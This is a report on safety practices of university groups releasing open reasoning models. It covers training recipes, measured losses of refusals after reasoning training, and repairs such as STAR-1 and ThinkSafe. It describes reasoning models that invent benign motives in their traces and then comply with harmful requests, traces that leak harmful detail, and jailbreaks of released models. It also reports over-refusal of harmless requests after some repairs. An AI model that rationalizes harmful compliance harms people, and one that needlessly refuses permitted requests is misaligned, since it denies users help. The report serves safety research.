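# Safety practices of university groups releasing open reasoning models

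## Which university groups release open reasoning models, and how do they make them?

An open reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies make most of them, but university laboratories have also released many since early 2025, often built by a few doctoral students and their supervisors. Once someone has downloaded a copy, its makers can no longer recall it, filter the requests it receives or see how people use it. A group therefore has to do most of its safety work before releasing the model.

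University groups are university laboratories or consortia that a university leads. Two institutions are borderline cases. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle with close university ties. The Institute of Foundation Models is part of a university, MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, but operates at the scale of a company.

### Reasoning models and reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Developers often describe a model's training, uses and limits in a short document called a model card, which they publish with the model. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think* shows the model's response when asked whether a dinosaur or a cow named Moo Moo would win a fight. The trace opens with "Okay, so the question is who would win in a fight", starts to break the problem into factors, and ends at a marker. The model then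 answers that the cow would win.

A trace is ordinary text, which the model generates piece by piece, as it does the answer. It can run very long on hard problems. MBZUAI let one of its models write up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per response during training, about the length of a short novel. The extra text helps most on problems that take many steps, such as those in competition mathematics or programming. Reasoning models were a novelty in 2024, but Raschka (2026) observed in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that almost all current language models either are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode.

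### Open weights and fully open models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for Harvard's course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) makes the usual distinction between open-weight and fully open models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so others can replicate it or study how it was made. Ai2's Olmo family is the standard example. Lambert cites Nvidia's Nemotron models as an intermediate case because the company publishes much of their data but not all.

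Safety researchers who have only a model's weights can test how it behaves but cannot trace that behaviour back to its training data. Ai2 says its published materials have helped independent researchers find unintended model behaviours and trace where a model's reasoning comes from.

A university laboratory may publish everything it made itself, including its training examples and scripts, but still have started from a company's model whose original training data nobody outside the company has seen. Strictly speaking, the result is an open-weight model for which only the last stage of training is fully documented.

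### The usual recipe

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. MBZUAI pre-trained four of its newest models on 22 trillion tokens each, far more than an ordinary laboratory can pay for. So a laboratory downloads a company's model and trains it further to reason. The company is usually Alibaba. In Lambert's list of the open-weight models that matter most for research, every entry since September 2024 is a version of its Qwen model. Qwen is attractive partly because its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice, whereas Meta's Llama models carry an acceptable-use policy.

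Laboratories add reasoning to a model through distillation, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or one followed by the other. A small problem shows the difference: how many two-digit numbers are multiples of 7? The answer is 13.

Distillation here means training a model, called the student, on the reasoning traces of a stronger model, called the teacher. The laboratory asks the teacher a question, such as how many two-digit multiples of 7 there are, and saves the reply. The trace might state that 98 is the fourteenth multiple of 7 and that 7 itself has only one digit, followed by the answer, 13. The question, trace and answer form one training example. Training adjusts the student's weights to make that exact trace and answer more probable given the question. After enough examples, the student writes similar traces for questions that were not in the data. It also learns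 the teacher's mistakes, because the method itself doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

Two early projects, s1 and LIMO, each used about a thousand carefully chosen training examples. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, instead ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on how to build a large set. For each variant they generated 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and kept whatever gave the best average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. Training on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B worked best, even though QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the benchmarks than DeepSeek-R1, whose traces they also tried. Sampling several answers to each question also helped, and let them enlarge a source at least sixteenfold. They tried many ways of verifying or filtering the answers, but none helped significantly. The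 final set had 1.2 million examples. The model they trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, solved 53% of the problems in AIME 2025, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 13% for the project's first 7B model.

RLVR needs only the question and the answer, 13, without a reasoning trace. The model writes a batch of attempts, say eight. Three end in 13 and score 1, and the other five score 0. Training then makes the text of the three more probable and the text of the five less so. The model learns to reach right answers more often, using reasoning that nobody demonstrated to it. The method works only where a program can check the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking, which is possible for many reasoning tasks, as one reason RLVR became central to reasoning models.

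Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the objective in one line. With slightly simpler symbols it is

J(θ) = E[ r(y, a) ], where (x, a) ~ D and y ~ π_θ(· | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and D for the dataset of questions x with their correct answers a. Given x, the model π_θ produces an answer y. In the simplest case, the reward r(y, a) is 1 if y matches a and 0 if it does not. E averages the reward over questions and attempts, and training looks for the weights that maximize this average, J. For the problem above, the eight attempts put J at about 3/8.

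The reward does not depend on the reasoning trace, so an attempt that reaches 13 through faulty reasoning earns as much as an elegant one. The formula also doesn't reward a model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, which reasoning training can make it less likely to do.

Zhao and colleagues extended RLVR by removing the dataset, so no person writes any questions, answers or traces. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner generates its own programming tasks, a Python interpreter runs them to establish the correct answers, and the same model then tries to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. To stop the model from generating trivial tasks, the training rewards it for proposing difficult ones. The reward is 0 if the model solves the task every time or never, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate, so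 a task it solves in two attempts out of eight gets a reward of 0.75.

Groups often combine these methods. A Berkeley group trained DeepScaleR by applying RLVR to a small Qwen model into which DeepSeek had already distilled its own reasoning model, R1. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think in three stages: fine-tuning on example responses, direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a better and a worse response), and then RLVR.

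### The main releases

The table lists the releases by date. "B" means billions of parameters. If a group built on a company's base model, "data" and "code" refer only to what the group added.

| Release | Group | Date | Base model | Method | Size | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Berkeley | January 2025 | Qwen2.5 | Distillation | 32B | Weights, data, code |
| s1 | Stanford and partners | January 2025 | Qwen2.5 | Distillation, about 1,000 examples | 32B | Weights, data, code |
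| LIMO | Shanghai Jiao Tong | February 2025 | Qwen2.5 | Distillation, about 1,000 examples | 32B | Weights, data, code |
| DeepScaleR | Berkeley | February 2025 | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | RLVR | 1.5B | Weights, data, code |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Tsinghua and partners | May 2025 | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | RLVR on self-made tasks | 3B to 14B | Weights, code |
| OpenThinker3 | Stanford, Washington, Berkeley and others | June 2025 | Qwen2.5 | Distillation, 1.2 million examples | 7B | Weights, data |
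| Olmo 3 Think | Ai2 (nonprofit) | November 2025 | Its own, Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning, preference training, RLVR | 7B, 32B | Fully open |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI (university institute) | January 2026 | Its own, K2-V2 | RLVR in two stages | 70B | Fully open |
| Apertus 1.5 | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | July 2026 | Its own, Apertus 1.0 | Further pre-training, then post-training | 8B, 70B | Fully open |
| K2-Horizon | MBZUAI (university institute) | September 2026 | Its own | RLVR and fine-tuning | 0.9B to 375B | Fully open |

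Every release in the table from the first half of 2025 builds on someone else's model, while every later release builds on the group's own model. Laboratories still fine-tune Qwen, but the most visible university releases of late 2026 come from groups that can afford pre-training.

Apertus is the clearest case of a university consortium releasing an open reasoning model. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, develop it with the national supercomputing centre (CSCS), and it was trained on the centre's Alps machine. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July. It is a general model with optional reasoning. Developers can switch on a thinking mode for the first time in this version, according to its model card, *apertus v1.5 8b*.

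K2-Horizon came out on 3 September 2026 and is by far the largest project in the table. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, the smallest meant for phones and the largest for servers with several processors. For the largest, the team used reinforcement learning to train five separate experts, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned the result. The merged model beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model from OpenAI, on one test of tool use, but it still lags on expert-level science questions. Three of the smaller models copy the layer counts and dimensions of Qwen3 models, but the team trained their weights from scratch.

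### Student projects, Ai2 and MBZUAI

University groups typically release a model as a by-product of a paper. *Absolute Zero* has eleven authors, from Tsinghua, Pennsylvania State University and an institute in Beijing, and its first author was a doctoral student. *OpenThoughts* has fifty, but they are spread over ten universities and several companies and research organisations. On such projects, the people who trained the model graduate or move on to the next paper, and no permanent team is responsible for looking after it.

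Guha and colleagues set out to find the best dataset, which they defined as the one that produces the highest-performing model. The model is therefore a way to measure the dataset's quality, and the benchmarks that guided every choice in making the model covered mathematics, code and science. Similarly, s1 and LIMO are evidence that a thousand good examples can improve a model substantially, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner is evidence that a model can improve without human data. Reviewers can judge such claims without anyone using the models for anything else. But the groups post the weights on the same public sites where companies release their products, and anyone who downloads them gets a working assistant.

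OpenThinker3 starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already safety-tuned, meaning trained to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The laboratory inherits this tuning but did not design it and does not have the data used for it. Zhao and colleagues mostly started from raw pre-trained models, which had not been safety-tuned. Neither recipe for reasoning calls for the laboratory to do any safety tuning itself.

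Ai2 differs from this pattern in most ways. It employs research staff and develops a continuing series of models rather than one-off releases for single papers. *Olmo 3* appeared on 20 November 2025, and an update, Olmo 3.1, followed within a month. Ai2 does its own pre-training, so any safety tuning in the finished model is also its own work. Its purpose is similar to that of a university laboratory. The model card describes Olmo 3 Think as intended for research and education, under the institute's guidelines for responsible use, and Ai2's latest release, the Olmicro suite of November 2026, contains five small models for studying how abilities develop during training.

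MBZUAI's institute is even less like a student project. Its first K2 Think, released in September 2025, was a 32B model. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) explains that the institute switched to its own base model for the second version to control the whole chain, and the institute called the result "fully sovereign". The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters story, describes K2-Horizon as part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI, and says the largest model is meant for businesses. The release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at successive points in training. An institute with these resources has the means to test its models at length before publishing them, which a handful of doctoral students with a paper deadline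 may not have.

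## What does reasoning training do to a model's refusals, and can they be restored?

A laboratory that builds on a company's instruction-tuned model starts with one that already refuses most harmful requests. Training that model on mathematics and code usually makes it refuse fewer of them, even though nothing in the training data is harmful.

Researchers had found this side effect before reasoning models existed. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-tuned chat models, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Both models had become less safe, which a well-meaning developer would have had little reason to expect. The effect was smaller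 than when someone deliberately trains a model on harmful examples to strip its safeguards.

The training objective shows how this can happen. Fine-tuning on n examples looks for the weights θ that maximize

log π_θ(y₁ | x₁) + log π_θ(y₂ | x₂) + … + log π_θ(yₙ | xₙ)

Here each x is a question and each y is the reply the model should learn, which for a reasoning model means a trace and an answer. The score depends only on questions in the training set, so if the set contains only mathematics, two versions of a model that write equally good mathematics get the same score, even if only one refuses harmful requests. Refusals survive only if the changes to the weights happen not to affect them. Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why training might weaken refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier, and the other is a tension between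 helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training a model to help makes it less likely to refuse.

### The OpenThinker models

Guha and colleagues measured the effect in their own models with two safety benchmarks and published the results in an appendix to the OpenThoughts paper. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The over-refusal rate is the share of these that a model declines.

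| Model | Over-refusal rate (XSTest) | Harmfulness rate (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting point | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for comparison | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 4.4% | 36.8% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 2.4% | 42.8% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 5.6% | 55.5% |

OpenThinker-7B gave replies with the worst possible grade to about 147 of the 400 harmful requests, a harmfulness rate of 36.8%. Alibaba's original Qwen model gave 58 such replies. Both models refused 11 of the 250 harmless requests. Training on 114,000 examples of mathematics, code, science and puzzles therefore added about 89 seriously harmful replies without changing the number of needless refusals.

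The harmfulness rate and ability both rose with each generation. The three OpenThinker models solved 25%, 39% and 53% of AIME 2025 problems. Guha and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off between reasoning and safety. They think the lack of safety data in OpenThinker3's training contributed to its harmfulness rate, and they recommend adding such data in future versions.

DeepSeek's distilled 7B model is an exception to the trade-off in their table. It solved 38% of AIME 2025, well ahead of OpenThinker-7B, but had a lower harmfulness rate. The OpenThinker generations also differ in training set size and question sources, so better reasoning is only one possible cause of the higher harmfulness rate. The changes in over-refusal are too small to interpret, since 2.4% and 5.6% are 6 and 14 requests out of 250.

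### How a reasoning trace can lead to compliance

An ordinary chat model usually refuses in its first few words. A reasoning model first writes a trace, which affects its answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025), from Brown University, examines these traces. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. In the cases the paper describes, the user doesn't attempt this, but the model rewords the request in its own trace.

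The researchers tested nine open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Three were different sizes of s1.1, an updated version of Stanford's s1. The others included two of DeepSeek's distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Each model received the 313 harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, and GPT-5 graded the final answers.

Before reasoning training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterward, they complied with 60% to 95%. These rates look much worse than OpenThinker's partly because Yong and Bach counted any answer graded 2 or higher as compliance, which includes replies with a single useful detail. They also fixed the traces at 500 tokens, so the rates might differ if the models could reason for longer.

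Often a trace describes a request as illegal or harmful, then supplies a good reason for it that the user never gave, such as research, security work, or writing a story. Some traces treat the question as hypothetical, list possible benefits of answering, or raise possible legal exceptions. The model then answers. Traces with such a sentence accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The other harmful answers need another explanation. GPT-5 also identified these traces. Yong and Bach checked it against 250 traces they had labelled by hand and found that about 94% of the traces it flagged contained a rationalization.

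Nothing in the training data taught the models to do this. The s1.1 models were trained on only about a thousand science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in that data. The pattern also appears without distillation, in UniReason, a 14B model trained from Qwen3 using only reinforcement learning.

Users can switch Qwen3's thinking mode on or off without changing the weights, so researchers can separate the effect of writing a trace from the effect of training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes at four model sizes and used a Claude model to judge the answers.

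| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Qwen3's answers were less safe with thinking on at every size, although the difference at 8B could be chance. Unsafe answers rose by about 2 to 9 percentage points, far less than Yong and Bach found after reasoning training. In Qwen3, at least, writing a reasoning trace does some harm by itself, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in unsafe answers when a laboratory trains an instruction-tuned model on a thousand puzzles.

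### Traces and answers in DeepSeek-R1

Users of an open-weight reasoning model can read its trace, so any harmful content there reaches them even if the final answer is a refusal. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Santa Cruz, Berkeley and Cisco (2025) used GPT-4o to judge the safety of traces and final answers separately. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests drawn from government regulations and company policies, 51.6% of answers from DeepSeek's R1 were safe, compared with 48.5% of its traces. On a set of requests that people had disguised to get past safeguards, the figures were 33.2% and 18.9%. Traces were less safe than answers on all four benchmarks where they compared the two, both for R1 and for a 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from it.

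The worst unsafe traces contain useful harmful information, followed near the end by a statement that the request is unethical, and then the model refuses. Milder ones identify the problem early and then go through safer replies, with some general facts along the way. GPT-4o could label both kinds unsafe.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the distilled 70B model with Llama 3.3, the safety-tuned model it came from. The share of safe answers fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on AIR-Bench, from 70.4% to 43.2% on a test about running malicious code, and on two other benchmarks. They conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test, but in their results disguised requests got past the distilled model less often than Llama 3.3 (75% versus 82%). A model that reasons about a request sometimes detects a disguise that a model answering immediately would miss.

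Among the unsafe answers, those from the reasoning models were more detailed and better organized. A harmfulness rate doesn't show this because it counts vague and thorough unsafe answers equally.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models to label the StrongReject requests as safe or unsafe, and the models got 95% to 99% right. So reasoning training seems to affect what a model does with its knowledge of what is harmful, rather than making it forget.

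To find out how, Yong and Bach studied the activations of s1.1-7B, the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each token. They first recorded the original Qwen model's activations as it complied with requests and as it refused them, and compared the two to get a direction, v, that represents compliance. The score for any later point in the text is, up to a scaling factor, the inner product ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the list of activations at that point. A high score means that the model's activations resemble those it has when it complies. They built a second direction in the same way to represent the model's estimate of how harmful a request is.

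When the two models read the same harmful requests, the original Qwen model had a strongly negative compliance score and s1.1-7B had a strongly positive one. Reasoning training had therefore made the model more compliant even before it began its trace. After a sentence in the trace that excused the request by assuming a good motive, the compliance score rose further, by 3.1 on average, and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. To check that these sentences caused the changes, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite them until they no longer contained an excuse. After the rewritten sentences, neither score changed noticeably. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

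This is good evidence, although most of it comes from one 7B model. *DataShield* (2026) similarly attributes the loss of safety in ordinary instruction tuning mainly to a general increase in compliance. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives another account, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that connects a harmful request to a refusal, without removing what the model needs to refuse. That would help explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to recover.

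*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, or only a small fraction of the weights. The effect on first tokens would matter especially for a reasoning model, whose first tokens belong to the trace. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless data does the most damage when it trains a model to answer questions it initially tended to refuse, and that ordinary harmless data does comparatively little. Models rarely refuse mathematics problems, so this finding doesn't explain why reasoning training has such a large effect.

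### Reasoning models that refuse well

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from Huawei, compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models: two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It also found that distillation and other later training can weaken safety. Both can be true because a company can include safety tuning in its reasoning training, whereas a laboratory following the usual distillation recipe adds reasoning to a finished model without further safety tuning.

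The nonprofit Ai2 published its Olmo 3 model at each stage of training, so outsiders can track how its refusals change. Latif and colleagues tested twelve versions of the 7B model on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. The pre-trained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, compared with 7.6% for the finished Think model and 3.9% for the finished Instruct model, which doesn't write traces. Reasoning training that includes safety work can therefore produce a model that is much safer than the pre-trained one. Ai2 used different data for the Think and Instruct models, so the gap between them may not be due to reasoning.

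Ai2 also released experimental versions that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The one trained on mathematics gave unsafe answers to 35.1% of the requests, close to the pre-trained model's 39.0%. A model without safety tuning has few refusals for reinforcement learning to remove, and rewarding correct math answers doesn't add any.

### The safety tax

The simplest way to restore a reasoning model's refusals is to train it again on examples of refusals. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this at Georgia Tech with s1.1-32B and LIMO, two of the best-known university models. Both started from the same 32B Qwen model.

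Huang and colleagues made two versions of the repair, each with a thousand examples. In the DirectRefusal data, every harmful question is followed by a short, fixed trace and then a refusal. The SafeChain data has long traces that reason about the request. They trained on each set for five passes, then measured the harmfulness rate on a thousand new requests and accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

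| Stage | s1.1-32B: harmfulness rate | s1.1-32B: GPQA | LIMO: harmfulness rate | LIMO: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 58.6% | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| After repair with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 35.4% | 1.2% | 34.9% |
| After repair with SafeChain | 30.8% | 51.5% | 30.5% | 41.4% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased both models' gains from reasoning training, leaving their GPQA scores below that of the Qwen model they came from. SafeChain reduced s1.1's accuracy less than DirectRefusal did and halved its harmfulness rate. With SafeChain, LIMO's accuracy fell by eight points and its harmfulness rate didn't improve.

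Huang and colleagues called the loss of accuracy a safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, later gave it an exact definition:

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

where J is the model's average score on reasoning problems, θ₀ its weights before the repair and θ its weights afterwards. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks, s1.1-32B scored 63.4% before the repair and 32.5% after DirectRefusal, a tax of 30.9 points. With SafeChain the tax was 7.1 points.

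The experiment shows that a careless repair can ruin a reasoning model, but not that every repair will. The model was trained for five passes on refusals alone, and DirectRefusal also trained it to cut its reasoning short. Yong and Bach avoided both problems by mixing safety examples into the reasoning data from the start. They added 50 examples from STAR-1, a public set of a thousand traces that reason carefully about safety policies, to the thousand examples for s1.1-7B. After they retrained the model from the original Qwen weights, its harmfulness rate on StrongReject was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the 50 examples. Its accuracy on mathematics and science didn't fall. A Llama model improved almost as much, from 81.7% to 8.1%.

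The repaired model still wrote rationalizations for complying in about 37% of the traces that led to safe answers, but it had become less compliant and refused anyway.

### Repairs that cost less accuracy

Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the safety tax, and several groups think it depends on the source of the training text. Safety examples usually come from another model, so training on them changes the student's style as well as its refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting existing safety data in the student's own style. Compared with ordinary training on the original data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset. The student lost more accuracy when the safety data was further from its own style.

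ThinkSafe, a method from the Korean university KAIST, the games company Krafton and Berkeley, gets the safety data from the student itself. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, start from the same observation as Yong and Bach, that a model which complies with a harmful request can often still recognize it as harmful. The method has four steps:

1. Put an instruction in front of each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.
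2. Let the model write a trace and an answer. For harmless requests, let it answer as usual.
3. Discard every reply that a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, judges unsafe.
4. Train the model on the remaining replies, paired with the original requests, without the added instruction.

Lee and colleagues justify this with a short piece of mathematics. Let p be the model's original distribution of replies to a request, and α the share of those replies that the classifier accepts. Let p⁺ be the model's own distribution over the accepted replies, and r the distribution of any other set of acceptable replies that it might learn from. Then

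KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another. If the classifier accepts a fifth of the model's replies, the first term is −log 0.2, or about 1.6, and no choice of safe training data can avoid it. The second term is zero only if the model learns from its own accepted replies, and training on another model's writing makes it larger. The extra instruction in step 1 also shifts the distribution a little, so the result holds exactly only for harmless requests.

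They compared ThinkSafe with older repairs on seven models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where accuracy is the average over four reasoning benchmarks:

| Repair | Harmfulness rate (HarmBench) | Over-refusal rate (XSTest) | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 41.2% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 24.4% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
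| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

None of the repairs in the table reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy, so that model showed no safety tax, though DirectRefusal did make it refuse more than a third of the harmless requests. The three older repairs lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on both Qwen3-0.6B and DeepSeek's distilled 8B model. ThinkSafe lowered it by 1 point on Qwen3-0.6B and by almost nothing on the DeepSeek model.

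These losses may be smaller than Huang's partly because Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of additional weights, a technique called LoRA, whereas Huang and colleagues changed the entire model. ThinkSafe's safety results may also be somewhat inflated, because versions of Llama Guard both selected the training replies and judged the final ones. The theory about style doesn't fit every case. On Qwen3-1.7B, the STAR-1 data was much further from the model's own writing than ThinkSafe's, yet the model repaired with STAR-1 was slightly better at reasoning.

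Studies have found very different rates of over-refusal after these repairs. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that over-refusal in DeepSeek's distilled 7B model rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePath. Lee and colleagues tested the same repairs on the same model with the same benchmark and got 2.4% and 0%. The most likely explanation is that Lee and colleagues applied the repairs more lightly, because SafePath hardly reduced harmful answers in their tests, while both repaired models in the other study refused every plainly harmful request. A group that reuses a published repair can't assume that it will get the published over-refusal rate.

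Sun and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and several companies, try to keep safety training from harming reasoning. Their method trains the model on safety and reasoning at the same time and compares the changes each would make to the weights. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. In a model with only two weights, for example, better reasoning might require a change of (0, 1) and better safety a change of (1, −1). The safety change would undo the reasoning change in the second weight, so the method reduces it to (1, 0). This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation assumes very small steps. Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

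By November 2026, the trade-off looked avoidable but not yet solved. Latif and colleagues at the company Cognizant made VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, safer using only 30 training requests, half of them harmful. They made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, had Claude Opus grade each copy's replies, moved the weights towards the copies that did best, and repeated this many times. Each update also pulled the weights back towards their original values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, about the level of the Qwen model it came from, while accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the result comes from a single training run, that the same Claude model graded both the training and the test, and that they had no adequate test for over-refusal.

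### What a small group would have to spend

The training that restores refusals takes little compute. Huang and colleagues repaired the 32B s1.1 model in 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain, on eight Nvidia H200 processors. That is at most 2 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). ThinkSafe took 3.05 hours on two H100s for the 0.6B version of Qwen3, or about 6 GPU-hours, including the time to generate the data. Larger models would take longer. Repairing the same model with reinforcement learning took Lee and colleagues 21.3 hours, seven times as long, and produced a less safe model with slightly better reasoning.

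Guha and colleagues used 22,000 GPU-hours to generate the reasoning traces for OpenThinker3 and another 25,000 to train it once. Testing it once on their reasoning benchmarks took 32 GPU-hours. A group that wants to know whether a repair has damaged its model has to repeat such tests, which can easily take more GPU-hours than the repair. Even so, 2 GPU-hours of repair and 32 of testing add up to less than 0.1% of the GPU-hours already used for the final dataset and model. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the repair and testing would add about $100 to the $141,000 cost of the dataset and model.

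STAR-1, SafeChain and DirectRefusal are all public, so a group can get safety data for free. The timing of safety training matters more than the price of the data. Adding 50 safety examples before training takes almost no extra compute, but a group that has already trained a model like OpenThinker3 would need another 25,000 GPU-hours to start again, so it would need a repair that can be applied after training. Some of these repairs also take work that isn't counted in GPU-hours. Latif's method used 90,000 graded replies, and the study's compute comparison leaves out the grading.

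A larger burden is people's time. Someone has to choose a repair, run it, test the model on harmful and harmless requests and on mathematics, and probably adjust the repair and try again, since published results vary so much from model to model. For two or three doctoral students, this could mean days or weeks of work that doesn't improve any of the benchmark scores in their paper.

Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may not work on models without earlier safety training, because it relies on what the model has already learned about refusing. Groups that start from a raw pre-trained model, as Zhao and colleagues mostly did for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, would have to do the safety tuning themselves.

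## What safety testing do university groups do before release?

A group can only repair lost refusals if it has noticed that they are gone. Groups differ in how hard they look before they publish a model's weights, and their testing falls into four levels:

1. **None reported.** The group publishes no safety results.
2. **Safety benchmarks.** The group runs fixed sets of test requests, and a program scores the replies.
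3. **Red-teaming by the group.** Its members, or programs they run, search for harmful behaviour and change their approach according to how the model responds.
4. **Red-teaming by outsiders.** People who did not build the model do the same before its release.

The levels describe how a group tests its model, not how safe the model is. A group that runs ten well-chosen benchmarks may learn more about its model's safety than one whose students spend an afternoon trying to fool their own model.

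A group with "none reported" may still have tested its model. A student might try fifty harmful requests and never write it up. Even Ai2, which documents its work unusually fully, mentions only in passing in its technical report that it chose between candidate versions of Olmo 3 partly by asking them informal "vibe-test" questions.

### A small sample

The table sorts five releases by what their groups have published. Two of them, the first K2 Think (September 2025) and a variant of Olmo 3 from the Technical University of Darmstadt, did not appear earlier in this report.

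| Release | Group | Level | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3 | Stanford, Washington, Berkeley and others | Safety benchmarks | Two benchmarks, in an appendix |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI (university institute) | Safety benchmarks | 23 public datasets, 100 requests from each |
| Olmo 3 Think | Ai2 (nonprofit) | Safety benchmarks | Ten benchmarks, at each stage of training after pre-training |
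| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI (university institute) | Red-teaming by the group | Benchmarks, plus red-teaming on regional and cultural topics |
| Olmo 3.1 7B Think | TU Darmstadt | Safety benchmarks | One average score |

Five releases are too few to show how university groups behave in general. The sample also favours groups that test, because a release with published safety scores is easy to assign to a level. Assigning a release to the lowest level would require searching its paper, model card, code and blog posts, so Sky-T1, s1, LIMO, DeepScaleR, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, Apertus 1.5 and K2-Horizon have not been assigned a level. The sample cannot show how often university groups release reasoning models without any safety testing.

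Outsiders have tested some of these models or related ones after release, which helps later users but comes too late to affect the decision to release. Researchers at Georgia Tech measured the harmfulness of s1.1 and LIMO, and Ai2 ran its own safety benchmarks on the first version of Apertus. The 70B Apertus model gave safe replies to 84.4% of plainly harmful requests but refused only 43.6% of harmful requests that used a role-play jailbreak.

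None of the five groups reports red-teaming by outsiders. The company Artificial Analysis independently evaluated K2 Think V2, but the results MBZUAI published from that evaluation cover reasoning ability, openness and how often the model makes up facts. Outsiders began red-teaming the first K2 Think only after its release, when a security researcher got past its safeguards within hours, as Çıtak (2025) reported in *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release*.

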